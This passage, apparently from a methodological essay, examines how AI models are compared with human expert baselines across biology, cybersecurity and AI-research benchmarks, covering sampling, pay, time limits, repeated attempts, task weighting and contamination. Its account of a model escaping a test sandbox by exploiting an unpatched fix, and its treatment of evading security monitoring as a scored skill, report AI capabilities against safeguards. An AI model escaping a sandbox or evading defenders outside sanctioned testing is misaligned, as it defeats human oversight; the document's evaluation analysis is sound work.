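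SecureBio later placed GPT-5.5 at the "100th percentile" on the same test, meaning it outscored every expert who had taken it. Even if nobody in a random sample of 36 experts beats a model, up to 8% of the population they were drawn from might still be able to, at 95% confidence. In a population of 5,000 virologists, that would be up to 400 people.

Random sampling is a very inefficient way to find top experts, so testers who care only about the best should look for them directly. A dozen people chosen for their confirmed exploits might include several from the top 1%, but the group's 80th percentile would not be the profession's. To learn about both the best experts and the profession as a whole, testers could give a short test to several hundred practitioners and a much longer one to the top scorers. The long test is necessary because some people will have done well on the short one by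 luck.

In a very narrow speciality, evaluators may be able to invite every practitioner. If there are only forty, a random dozen has a 30% chance of including the best one. Contacting all forty would take more effort than contacting a dozen, but far less than finding 299 people.

### Volunteering and pay

All these calculations assume that everyone the testers choose agrees to take part. In practice people can refuse, and the best experts may be more or less likely to refuse than their colleagues.

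Suppose that the top fifth of security researchers are busy, so only 5% of them agree to be tested, compared with 20% of everyone else. Only about 6% of the participants will then come from the top fifth. The chance that a group of 12 includes none of them will be 48%, rather than the 7% it would be if everyone were equally likely to agree. The 80th percentile among the participants will be at about the 68th percentile of the profession, so a model could appear better than four-fifths of security researchers when it is better than only about two-thirds.

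The bias can also go the other way. People who enjoy difficult puzzles may be eager to take part, while weaker researchers may stay away for fear of embarrassment. If 20% of the top fifth accept and only 5% of the others do, half the participants will come from the top fifth. The 80th percentile of participants will then be at about the 92nd percentile of the profession, so a model that scores below it may still be better than 90% of researchers. A large sample doesn't fix either bias, because it can be just as unrepresentative as a small one.

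Pay affects both who takes part and how hard they try. Epoch AI gave prizes of up to $1,000 to the winning teams and $150 to the other participants, or about $33 an hour for a four-and-a-half-hour contest. That may attract a student, but a researcher who can earn tens of thousands of dollars from a single browser exploit would need another reason to take part. Even well-qualified participants may put in little effort if they receive the same fee whatever they do. STREAM points out that a poorly motivated group can produce an artificially low baseline and make a model look more dangerous than it is.

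Bonuses for high scores encourage effort, but they also give people a reason to cheat, and the easiest way to cheat is now to ask an AI model. Zhang and colleagues could not rule out that novices in their control group, who weren't allowed to use language models, had secretly used them. They thought it unlikely because most of those doing the written tasks worked on site for an hourly wage with no performance bonus. But without a bonus, these participants also had little financial reason to do their best. For a baseline of top experts, it is probably better to pay bonuses and supervise the test.

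### How the summary changes the bar

Testers must also decide which human score the model has to beat. In Epoch AI's contest, eight teams of four or five people attempted 23 problems. The average team solved 19%, the strongest solved about 26%, and 35% of the problems were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model from 2025, solved 22%, which beat the average team but not the strongest team or all the teams combined.

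Epoch AI thought 19% was somewhat too low as a human baseline, because no team had specialists in all four advanced subjects. It thought 35% was too high, because it was based on up to eight human attempts at each problem, compared with only one by the model. It settled on roughly 20% to 30%, and the model's score is near the bottom of that range.

The combined score depends on how good each team is and how much the teams' successes overlap. If every team had an independent 19% chance of solving each problem, the eight together would have solved about 81% of the problems. They solved far fewer because several teams tended to solve the same problems, while most problems went unsolved. Adding teams can raise the combined score but never lower it, which makes a larger baseline harder to beat.

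The best individual's score also tends to rise with the size of the group. On average, the best of *n* randomly chosen people is at the *n*/(*n* + 1) point of the population, which is the 67th percentile for two people, the 92nd for twelve and the 97th for 36. "Better than the best human" is a much stronger claim if hundreds of top experts attempted a task than if only two ordinary practitioners did. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in experimental research, recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt at each task as its bar. Burnell and colleagues note that beating the sample's maximum is a somewhat stronger test than reaching its 99th percentile, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

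Another option is to combine the experts' answers. For a fourth biology test, a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing, OpenAI used a "consensus expert baseline" of 80%. This is apparently the score obtained by taking the experts' most common answer to each question. GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, or 90% if its refusals count as successes. Counting refusals as successes is a sensible precaution when assessing whether a model might be dangerous, but a claim that the model matches experts should be based on answers it gave.

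A panel that answers by majority vote can do much better than its members. Suppose that eleven experts each have a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, independently of one another. A majority of them will be right about 75% of the time. The advantage shrinks if the experts have the same training and make the same mistakes, and the majority may even do worse than its best member. A consensus score of 80% is therefore a demanding bar, but we can't infer from it what a typical expert, or the best one, would score.

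The right way to summarize the experts' results depends on the claim. A developer who says that a model matches a typical expert should compare it with the median or the mean. For a claim about top experts, the developer needs to state a percentile and test enough people to estimate it. If the claim is that no human team could do better, the developer should compare the model with the best attempt at each task, provided that strong specialists attempted every task. Since readers may care about a different claim from the developer's, it would help to publish each participant's result on each task, with names removed. Anyone could then calculate the other summaries and see whether the model still did better.

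## How do time limits, tools and repeated attempts change the comparison?

People and AI models both do better with more time but improve at different rates, so which one scores higher can depend on the time limit. A model can often produce a working program within minutes, while an expert may spend the first hour reading the instructions and still be improving the result a week later. The table below gives invented scores for a model and an expert on the same open-ended task.

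| Time allowed | Model | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50 | 10 |
| 8 hours | 60 | 55 |
| 40 hours | 62 | 75 |
| 120 hours | 63 | 80 |

The model will beat the expert in a test that lasts one working day, but the expert will win if the test lasts a working week.

RE-Bench, which the non-profit evaluator METR released in November 2024, shows this pattern in real data. It has seven open-ended tasks in AI research, and 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at them. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agent. The experts' 32-hour score is the best of four eight-hour attempts, not the result of one person working for four days.

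Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a podcast episode about RE-Bench, reported that leading models of the time scored between the 10th and 40th percentiles of human experts when given eight hours. Taking the best of several runs raised the models' ranking, but not to the level of the top experts. These models are now two years old, and in *TasteVal*, a newer test of AI research described below, the experts did not catch up with the models later on.

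*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) compared models with human contestants in 40 programming contests on the Japanese site AtCoder. Nobody knows the perfect answer to the contest problems, such as planning delivery routes, so contestants keep improving their programs until time runs out. Short contests last about four hours and long ones last one to two weeks. OpenAI's o4-mini-high, which had four hours to test and revise its programs, earned a rating in the top 11.8% of contestants. Its average performance was 1677 in short contests and 1307 in long ones, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 3500.

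This may mean that the model uses long periods poorly, but the experiment can't show that because the model had four hours in the long contests too, while the people had a week or more.

Imajuku and colleagues also think the rating overstates the model's skill. AtCoder's ratings reward excellent results without penalizing bad ones, to encourage people to take risks. The model's average performance was only in the top 22.3%. The model reached a performance of 1600 on 32.5% of the problems, compared with 56.2% for people with similar ratings. It also wrote more than 100 programs, far more than a person could try even in a long contest.

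The scaffold can matter as much as the time limit. On a subset of ten problems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a basic scaffold ranked in the top 56.9% of contestants by average performance. When Imajuku and colleagues added advice about standard techniques and a search that explored many candidate programs at once, the model rose to the top 6.8% under the same four-hour limit. The cost per problem rose from about $8 to $100.

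### Equal hours, equal cost or unlimited effort

Giving the model and the experts the same number of hours is the right rule for a claim about deadlines. A company that has until tomorrow morning to find the flaw an intruder used needs to know who can find it by then. But an hour is not the same amount of effort for a model as for a person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, and their owner can also run many copies at once. Anyone making a claim based on equal hours should therefore state how many copies ran.

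Equal cost is a better rule for someone choosing between paying for the expert and paying for the model. Suppose the expert in the table costs $150 an hour and the model costs $10. A budget of $1,200 buys eight hours from the expert, who scores 55, or 120 hours from the model, which scores 63. With $6,000, the expert can work for 40 hours and score 75, while the model will probably still score in the sixties.

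METR (2026) defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which people become more cost-effective than the agent. It applied this measure to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. The Decoder reports that some models' horizons were in the low thousands of dollars, compared with an estimated $250,000 of human effort on the whole project. The newest model in that analysis was Claude Opus 4.8. On four *TasteVal* tasks, the later Opus 5.5 did better than people at lower cost at every budget tested, so no expenditure horizon appeared within that range.

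Results at equal cost can go out of date quickly. In *TasteVal*, a small change to how the scaffold reused earlier text cut one part of the cost about fivefold without affecting performance. Another approach is to compare what each side spends to reach a fixed score, but METR (2026) points out that this gives a finite answer only if the model can reach that score.

Unlimited effort on both sides is the right rule for claims about what a model can do at all. A government may care more about whether a well-funded attacker could use a model to break into a power grid than about whether hiring people would be cheaper. Nobody can run an unlimited test, but testers can raise the budget until scores stop improving. In the AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks, scores were still improving at 100 million tokens. The scaffold also has to let the model use a large budget. *How Inference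 Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes runs of one of those simulations, The Last Ones, in which the scaffold condensed the model's earlier work so that the model could continue.

A limit chosen for another purpose can make a model look weaker than it is. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in one set of hacking tests so that AISI can compare models over time. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how their success rate falls as tasks get longer. The cap is reasonable for tracking progress but a poor basis for claiming that experts are better than the model. If the model gets enough tokens for its score to level off, a fair test would also give the experts weeks of time, colleagues to consult and their usual tools.

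### Measured and estimated human times

Many claims compare how long people and models take rather than how they score. The human times may be measured or estimated, and news reports rarely make clear which. The AI Security Institute timed experts on just over a third of its short hacking tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It has only a few human baselines for the six longest tasks, which matter most for judging the strongest models.

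The human time for The Last Ones is an estimate. The AI Security Institute puts it at 20 hours in its post on Claude Mythos Preview. *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026), written about the same results a week after Anthropic announced the model, gives the institute's figure as 14 hours. The published figure therefore seems to have changed, but the institute's post doesn't mention a change or explain the 20-hour estimate. The increase makes the model's achievement sound 43% larger, although the range has the same 32 steps. An estimate may also leave out dead ends, especially if the person making it already knows the route through the network.

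In another widely reported comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved a reverse-engineering task in 10 minutes and 22 seconds. Reverse engineering means working out how a program functions without its source code. According to Digital Today, the institute explained that a human expert "could spend about 12 hours" on the task. It is unclear from that wording whether the institute timed someone or estimated the figure. Even if one expert did take 12 hours, another might have taken five or thirty.

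Taken at face value, the two times make GPT-5.5 about 70 times as fast as the expert on this task, but they don't measure how often it succeeds. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives its average success rate on the institute's expert-level tasks as 71.4%. To learn whether an expert would have done better overall, the institute would need to give experts the whole set and measure their success rate too.

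### How METR calculates time horizons

The best-known measure that depends on human times is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR hires professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and security. It usually rates the length of a task by the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. For some tasks it has no reliable human times and uses estimates. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. Rearranging a formula from METR (2026), a note on modelling assumptions, gives

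> chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and β is 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a 30-minute task, a 50% chance on a two-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour task. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works, which is usually much less than two hours.

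Counting only successful human attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose ten experts try a task with an eight-hour limit. Four finish, in three, four, five and six hours, and the other six run out of time. The geometric mean of the successful times is about 4.4 hours, although most of the experts needed more than eight. An agent that solves the task gets credit for a 4.4-hour task, which understates its ability.

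Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and consider it most serious for the longest tasks, where often fewer than half the attempts succeeded. Their pay scheme made it worse because people could earn more by guessing quickly or by giving up and moving on. Survival analysis, a statistical method, could use the failures by treating an unsuccessful eight-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than eight hours. In a METR (2026) note on the measure's limitations, one of the paper's main authors agrees that this would lengthen the ratings. The team left failures out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task.

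Other biases make the tasks look longer. METR's professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task without the background knowledge of someone already working on the project. METR therefore thinks its times are probably too long for experts doing equivalent work in their own jobs. According to the note, top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. Because a time horizon compares an agent with skilled newcomers to a project, a claim about top experts needs times from those experts.

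The horizon also doesn't show how often people succeed. A model that fails half of all eight-hour tasks may still do better than professionals, if they fail more than half. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a LessWrong post, addresses this by finding the task length at which the model's success curve crosses the human one. For Claude Opus 4.5, this method gives the figure in the title. That figure would fall to 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's participants on the longest tasks. A measure that changes this much when the human data improve can't support a claim of expert parity, though the post's projected date for reaching human level moves only from early to late 2026.

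How long a task takes humans is an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

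### Typical and maximum performance

Even a carefully timed expert may not have been trying very hard. In 1988 the psychologists Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Lawrence Fogli compared supermarket cashiers' speed in a short test with their speed on ordinary days, as recorded by the tills. The correlation was weak, so the fastest cashiers in the test were often not the fastest at work. The psychologists called the test results maximum performance and the everyday results typical performance. People show their maximum when they know that someone is evaluating them, accept an instruction to do their best, and need to keep up the effort only briefly.

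A claim that a model matches the best humans should be based on a comparison with experts' maximum performance, but their typical performance is more relevant if the model would take over somebody's daily work. The gap between the two may be large in security, where a researcher with a month to win a contest works differently from one who has to review a program every week.

Developers let users choose how much a model reasons before it acts. In *TasteVal*, where a score of 1 means equal to the human experts, Claude Opus 5.0 scored 0.58 at low effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. It reached 2.11 in a scaffold that made it keep thinking while it waited for results. Depending on the effort level and scaffold, a tester could report that the same model was well below or well above the experts.

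Familiar tools also help people perform at their best. A professional reverse engineer may have spent years writing scripts for one analysis tool. If the test computer has a different tool, the measured time includes learning it. Testers can let experts bring their own equipment or give them paid practice before timing starts.

Whether to let the experts use AI is a harder decision, since many professionals now use it every day. A comparison with unaided experts can support a claim about how the model performs against human skill alone. But a company that already gives its staff an AI model will want to know whether the new model working alone beats the staff with their current tools. That requires a baseline in which the experts use those tools, and testers should report which model each expert had.

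### TasteVal's experts

*TasteVal*, published in October 2026, is one of the most careful attempts so far to give people and models equal conditions. It measures how well a researcher designs experiments and learns from the results. Its eight tasks include choosing data to train a language model and making a model resist hostile prompts. The developers wrote new tasks and kept them private to prevent contamination.

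The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and had research experience directly related to their tasks. Before starting, each expert was told only in outline what the problem would be, and spent 4 to 16 paid hours studying the field and writing a short review. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

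Experts and models each had 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a powerful AI chip, to use within 120 hours of real time. They described each experiment in words to Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the program, ran it and reported the results without being told whether it was working for a person or a model. Because Claude wrote all the code, no one could beat a better scientist by programming faster. The experts were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Each submission's final score came from data that neither the experts nor the models under test could see.

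The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the computing time the expert needed to reach a score divided by the computing time the model needed to reach the same score. If the best expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. A second measure compares the final results on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1. The table shows four of the 20 models, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

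| Model | Compute multiplier | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |

Opus 5.5 reached results comparable to the experts' with less than half the computing time, but its final results were only 14% better, so "twice as good as experts" would be a misleading summary. The intervals for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra include 1, so the evidence that they beat the experts is weaker. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks, which *TasteVal* treats as missing data. Excluding that task for all the models and the experts hardly changes either model's multiplier.

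Opus 5.5's lead was stable across time limits, unlike the agents' lead in RE-Bench. When the developers recalculated the results as if every run had ended earlier, its multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 for any limit from 10 to 40 hours. They also saw no clear sign that the experts would have overtaken the models with more computing time. The average run cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, including salary, so a comparison at equal cost would have favoured the model even more.

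The comparison favored the experts in one respect, because it set their best attempt on each task against the model's average over six runs. But with 24 experts and eight tasks, there were only three experts per task, and the best of three randomly chosen people is on average at the 75th percentile. The result is good evidence that Opus 5.5 outperforms experienced researchers on these tasks, but not that it matches the best in the world. The confidence intervals account for luck in the choice of tasks and in the model's runs, but they treat the experts' results as fixed, so they don't account for the possibility that three other experts would have done better.

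The experts may also have needed more practice with the set-up. An automatic monitor rejected about six of their proposed experiments per run, compared with fewer than one for Opus 5.5, usually because the description was too vague. Their rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten hours of computing than in the first ten, which suggests they were still learning how to give instructions. Rejected proposals used no computing time, so the effect on the scores was probably small, but a few practice experiments beforehand would have removed this doubt.

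In the transcripts that the developers reviewed, people were better at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored any gains smaller than that, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The tasks gave everyone a reliable score after each submission. When the developers withheld this score on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. No experts attempted that version, and they might also have done worse without the score.

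### What repeated attempts add

If a model has probability *p* of succeeding in one run, and the runs are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* runs is

> 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

In its first published results on The Last Ones, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 runs. If its true success rate is 30%, the chance of at least one success is 66% in three runs, 83% in five and 97% in ten. The same ability can therefore be reported as a 30% success rate or, with ten attempts allowed, a 97% success rate. The 97% figure is also uncertain, because three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. At 7%, the chance of at least one success in ten runs is only about 50%.

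The formula fails if the model cannot do some of the tasks. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to GPT-5's time horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had had an independent 50% chance of success, ten attempts per task would have solved 99.9% of the tasks. If GPT-5 keeps failing the tasks it has always failed, more attempts will not take it much beyond two-thirds. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) lists correlated runs as one of five things that can bias estimates from repeated runs. Testers should therefore run as many attempts as their claim covers, instead of calculating the result from an average success rate.

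Counting the best of ten attempts is fair when failures do little harm and someone can tell which attempt succeeded. An attacker who has a copy of a program can try thousands of exploits on a private computer and use only the one that works. A claim about such attacks can therefore report the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, as long as it also states the total cost of the attempts.

Counting a model as successful if any one of its attempts succeeds is not fair when a failure has consequences. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of breaking into a company's network on each attempt, and each failure has a 50% chance of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out. Its chance of ever getting in is at most about 46%, however many attempts its owner planned. A failed attempt could also crash the target or reveal a zero-day that the attacker hoped to keep secret.

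The count is also misleading if nobody can tell which attempt succeeded. A model that writes ten reports about a possible flaw, one of them correct, has helped only if a reader can find the correct one with reasonable effort. To study the best of several runs, *TasteVal* chose the run with the highest score on data the model was allowed to see, then reported that run's score on the hidden data. Choosing by the hidden score would have given the model credit for a choice it could not have made in practice.

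If the claim is about who does better under the same rule, experts need as many attempts as the model. An expert who succeeds 60% of the time beats a model that succeeds 30% of the time when each has one attempt, but loses if the model has ten attempts and the expert still has one. With three independent attempts, the expert would also do better, succeeding about 94% of the time. But one person's attempts aren't independent, because people remember what went wrong, and a model that starts each run afresh has no such memory. Testers can let the expert return to the task after a break and let the model keep its notes, or give the task to several experts and compare them with the same number of separate model runs.

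## How does the choice of tasks affect the result?

If experts and a model have the same time, tools and number of attempts, the comparison is fair for the tasks in the test, but those tasks are rarely a random sample of the profession's work. Testers prefer short tasks because experts are expensive. They also prefer tasks with a precise goal that a program can check, because a model may need hundreds of runs.

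AI models do especially well on tasks like these. In their 2026 review, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues found that models had overtaken expert baselines on a growing set of "bounded, well-specified, evaluable" tasks, while people kept an advantage in long projects and truly unfamiliar problems. Much of their evidence for that advantage dates from 2025 or earlier, so the advantage has probably shrunk since.

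A penetration tester working for a bank has to choose which of its thousands of machines to attack, and then attack them without alerting its security team. A tester who finds forty flaws also has to tell the bank which three to fix first. In a typical capture-the-flag (CTF) task, the organisers choose the target, nobody defends it, and the task ends when the flag is found. A CTF score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model can choose targets, work against active defenders, avoid detection or prioritise flaws.

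### Why the AI Security Institute started building cyber ranges

The AI Security Institute at first relied heavily on capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs). Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute often had only a short time with a new model before its release, so it needed tests that a computer could grade. Public CTFs also provide a free human baseline, because hundreds of people may have attempted each one. But players also publish their solutions, which can end up in a model's training data.

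Ghanem mainly complained that CTFs were unrealistic. They mostly ran on Linux servers, but an attacker on a corporate network also has to deal with Windows. Each challenge had at most a handful of connected containers, so a quick scan would reveal the whole layout. They had few false leads and required little reconnaissance, which is boring for players but may be where models and people differ most. CTFs with good defensive monitoring were very hard to find, although Ghanem said that avoiding monitoring was probably the first skill to check.

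The institute therefore began building cyber ranges out of virtual machines with different operating systems, and put firewalls between parts of the network. In these ranges, a document on one machine might contain clues about another part of the network, as in a real company.

These ranges are a better sample of an attacker's work, but they still leave things out. The ones Ghanem described start with the attacker already inside the network, so they don't test the initial break-in, and those used for Mythos Preview still had no active defenders. The institute also gave up its free human baseline, because it has to pay experts to spend days on a private range. The most realistic tests often have the weakest human data for this reason.

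### How weighting changes the headline

Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. One of Irregular's test suites has 22 "atomic" challenges, each with a single objective. They cover network attack, including mapping a network and getting past firewalls; vulnerability research, including reverse engineering, cryptography and writing exploits; and evasion, which means avoiding detection by security tools.

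The first three rows of the table give the average success rates from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which also covers OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The other rows combine these rates in different ways.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |
| *Equal average* | 77% | 84% |
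| *Half the weight on evasion* | 70% | 76% |
| *Weakest skill only* | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra's headline score can be 84%, 76% or 52%, and its improvement over the earlier model can be seven points or one, depending on the rule used to combine its scores on different skills. The best rule depends on the claim. If the claim is about helping people find flaws in their own source code, evasion should have no weight because they don't need to hide, and the model's score is 100%. For a claim about breaking into a closely watched network, the weakest skill matters most because a single alarm may end the attack.

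Testers who report only the share of tasks solved are weighting each type of task by how many they wrote, perhaps without noticing. If a suite has twenty vulnerability tasks and two evasion tasks, evasion counts for 9% of the total only because the testers wrote fewer evasion tasks.

We can't tell from these figures whether the model matches experts, because there are no human scores to compare them with. Suppose that experts averaged 90% on network attack, 80% on vulnerability research and 95% on evasion. If the first two areas have equal weight, the experts score higher overall only if evasion counts for more than about 26% of the total. But if the experts scored below 52% on evasion, they couldn't lead under any weighting, because the model would be better at evasion and has full marks in the other two areas. Testers should therefore publish the experts' and the model's scores in each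 area, and choose any weights before they see the results.

### Do people know which tasks are hard for a model?

Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges involving real software and devices, such as databases and phones. Irregular doesn't plant any flaws in them or tell the model where to look. The model succeeded on 63% of the challenges labelled Easy, 30% of the Medium ones, 39% of the Hard ones and none of the seven Elite ones.

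If the difficulty labels were right for this model, it should have succeeded more often on Medium challenges than on Hard ones. According to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, the company predicts the difficulty of each challenge before any model attempts it. The factors it considers include how readable the code is, how closely security researchers have already examined it, what access the attacker starts with, how many flaws an attack will probably have to combine, and how strong the defences are. For a phone or other device, the company starts with the score of similar software and adjusts it for the device. After the runs, it compares its predictions with the models' results.

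Judgements of this kind can predict well how hard a task is for people. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* describes an earlier method, in which a judge who knows the solution scores how hard it is to read the code, find the flaw and write the exploit, and how much specialist knowledge the task needs. Irregular applied it to 16 challenges from a 2023 Australian CTF contest. The scores explained 83% of the variation in how many teams solved each challenge, measured on a logarithmic scale.

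But this method can't score a challenge whose flaw nobody has found yet, so the FrontierCyber predictions have to rely on less information. Irregular also warned that challenges might not be equally hard for people and models.

The results suggest, but don't prove, that the difficulty labels have diverged from how hard the tasks are for models. Even with 100 Medium and 100 Hard challenges that were equally hard for the model, a gap of nine points or more would appear by chance about one time in five. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate also didn't fall as the labels got harder, at 14% on Easy, 15% on Medium and 17% on Hard. The tasks labelled Easy were easier for GPT-6 Astra, however. It failed all seven Elite challenges, but with so few, its true success rate on them could plausibly be as high as 35%.

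Experts have also misjudged individual tasks. Lee and Brumley (2026) report in *ExploitBench* that Mythos Preview carried out an attack that Lee and another exploit writer had discussed and rejected as too complex to work reliably. People may reject a plan with many delicate steps that a model could carry out by repeatedly testing and correcting each one.

The difficulty of a challenge can also change within hours. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a challenge to escape from a sandbox. Fifty-five minutes before the test began, the sandbox's developers had added a fix to their source code, but the installed version didn't include it yet. The model noticed the change, worked out what it fixed and escaped about four hours into the test. An expert attempting the challenge a day earlier would not have had that clue. Irregular therefore advises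 comparing models only on the same version of the benchmark at the same time, and the same rule should apply to any human baseline.

The main problem for claims of expert parity is that readers may infer too much from the difficulty labels. A person who can solve 39% of the hard problems in a field can usually solve most of the medium ones, but this model solved fewer than a third of them. A model that solves hard tasks therefore can't be assumed to do everything experts consider easier. We also can't tell how many experts could solve the hard tasks unless some of them have tried.

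### Contamination

A model may also find a task easy because it has seen the answer. ExploitBench consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a description, the source code and the patch that fixed the flaw, but no working exploit. It earns credit for up to 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to making the program run any code the attacker chooses (arbitrary code execution). In May 2026, Lee and Brumley reported that Mythos Preview reached the final step on 18 of the 41 flaws.

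GPT-6 Astra scored 100% four months later, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that contamination might have inflated this result. On one task, the model failed to exploit a flaw from 2023. It then recalled a different flaw, from 2024, worked out an attack based on it and received full credit.

Lee and Brumley tried to prevent models from copying published exploits. Their grader changes the relevant memory addresses between rounds, so an exploit with fixed addresses fails. It rejected 429 such submissions. But the grader can't stop a model from remembering a different flaw and writing a new exploit for it. In *ExploitGym* (2026), a similar benchmark, an AI judge also checks that the exploit uses the intended flaw.

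A model can use memory without cheating. Human exploit writers study one another's work, and much of their skill is recognising familiar kinds of mistake. Lee and Brumley saw models use general techniques in much the same way. Remembering techniques can help with new flaws, but claims about new flaws still have to be tested on new ones, because a model may have solved older tasks by remembering their particular solutions.

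OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after the cutoff for GPT-6 Astra's training data. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives concerns about contamination as the reason. The scores on both tests come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, 41 older flaws | 78.5% | 100% |
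| OpenAI's test, 20 newer flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% |

Contamination may not explain all of the 61-point drop in GPT-6 Astra's score, because the two tests were scored differently. For ExploitBench, OpenAI combined the model's progress over five attempts at each flaw and gave partial credit for intermediate steps. For the newer test, it reported how often the model achieved arbitrary code execution. That test has 20 flaws, so a simple count of those solved would give a multiple of 5%, and the reported 39.0% is presumably an average over several attempts. If the model had an independent 39% chance on every attempt, it would succeed at least once in five attempts on about 92% of the flaws. The real figure is probably lower, because the model may fail every time on some flaws, but the difference in scoring alone could account for much of the drop.

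The newer flaws may also be harder. OpenAI says that some of them may not allow arbitrary code execution under the test's conditions, so even a perfect exploit writer might score below 100%. To measure contamination, OpenAI would need to score both tests the same way and give both to experts who had not studied any of the flaws. If the experts' scores fell as much as the model's, that would mean the newer flaws are harder. If only the model's score fell, contamination would be the more likely explanation.

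The new test is still much better evidence of how the model would handle a flaw that became public tomorrow. GPT-6 Astra kept its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, although a limit on the number of steps held GPT-5.6 Sol back. With fewer such restrictions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%, which reduced GPT-6 Astra's lead from seven times its success rate to between three and four times.

Another way to detect contamination is to check whether a model knows things it couldn't have worked out. Margondai and colleagues cite research on SWE-bench, a widely used programming test. The research found that models given only a bug's description could name the faulty file far more often in software projects included in SWE-bench than in other projects.

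### Selecting tasks by who has solved them

Testers often choose tasks that current models fail, because a test that every model passes can't measure progress. They may also choose tasks that an expert has already solved, so they know a solution exists. Both choices can distort a comparison with people.

Suppose a field has 1,000 tasks, and a model and a group of experts can each solve 600 of them. Both can solve the same 450 tasks, each can solve 150 that the other can't, and neither can solve the remaining 250. The table shows how they would score if the testers kept only some of the tasks.

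| Tasks kept | Number | Experts | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 60% | 60% |
| Those the model failed | 400 | 37.5% | 0% |
| Those the experts solved | 600 | 100% | 75% |

Choosing only tasks that the model failed reduces its score to zero, while choosing only tasks that experts solved raises it to 75%, because many of the discarded tasks were too hard for everyone. Both methods make the experts appear better than the model, although they are equally good across the whole field.

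The first method also exaggerates later progress. If another model solved 600 of the 1,000 tasks, but not exactly the same 600 as the first, it would score above zero on the tasks that the first model failed and seem to be an improvement, even though it was no better overall.

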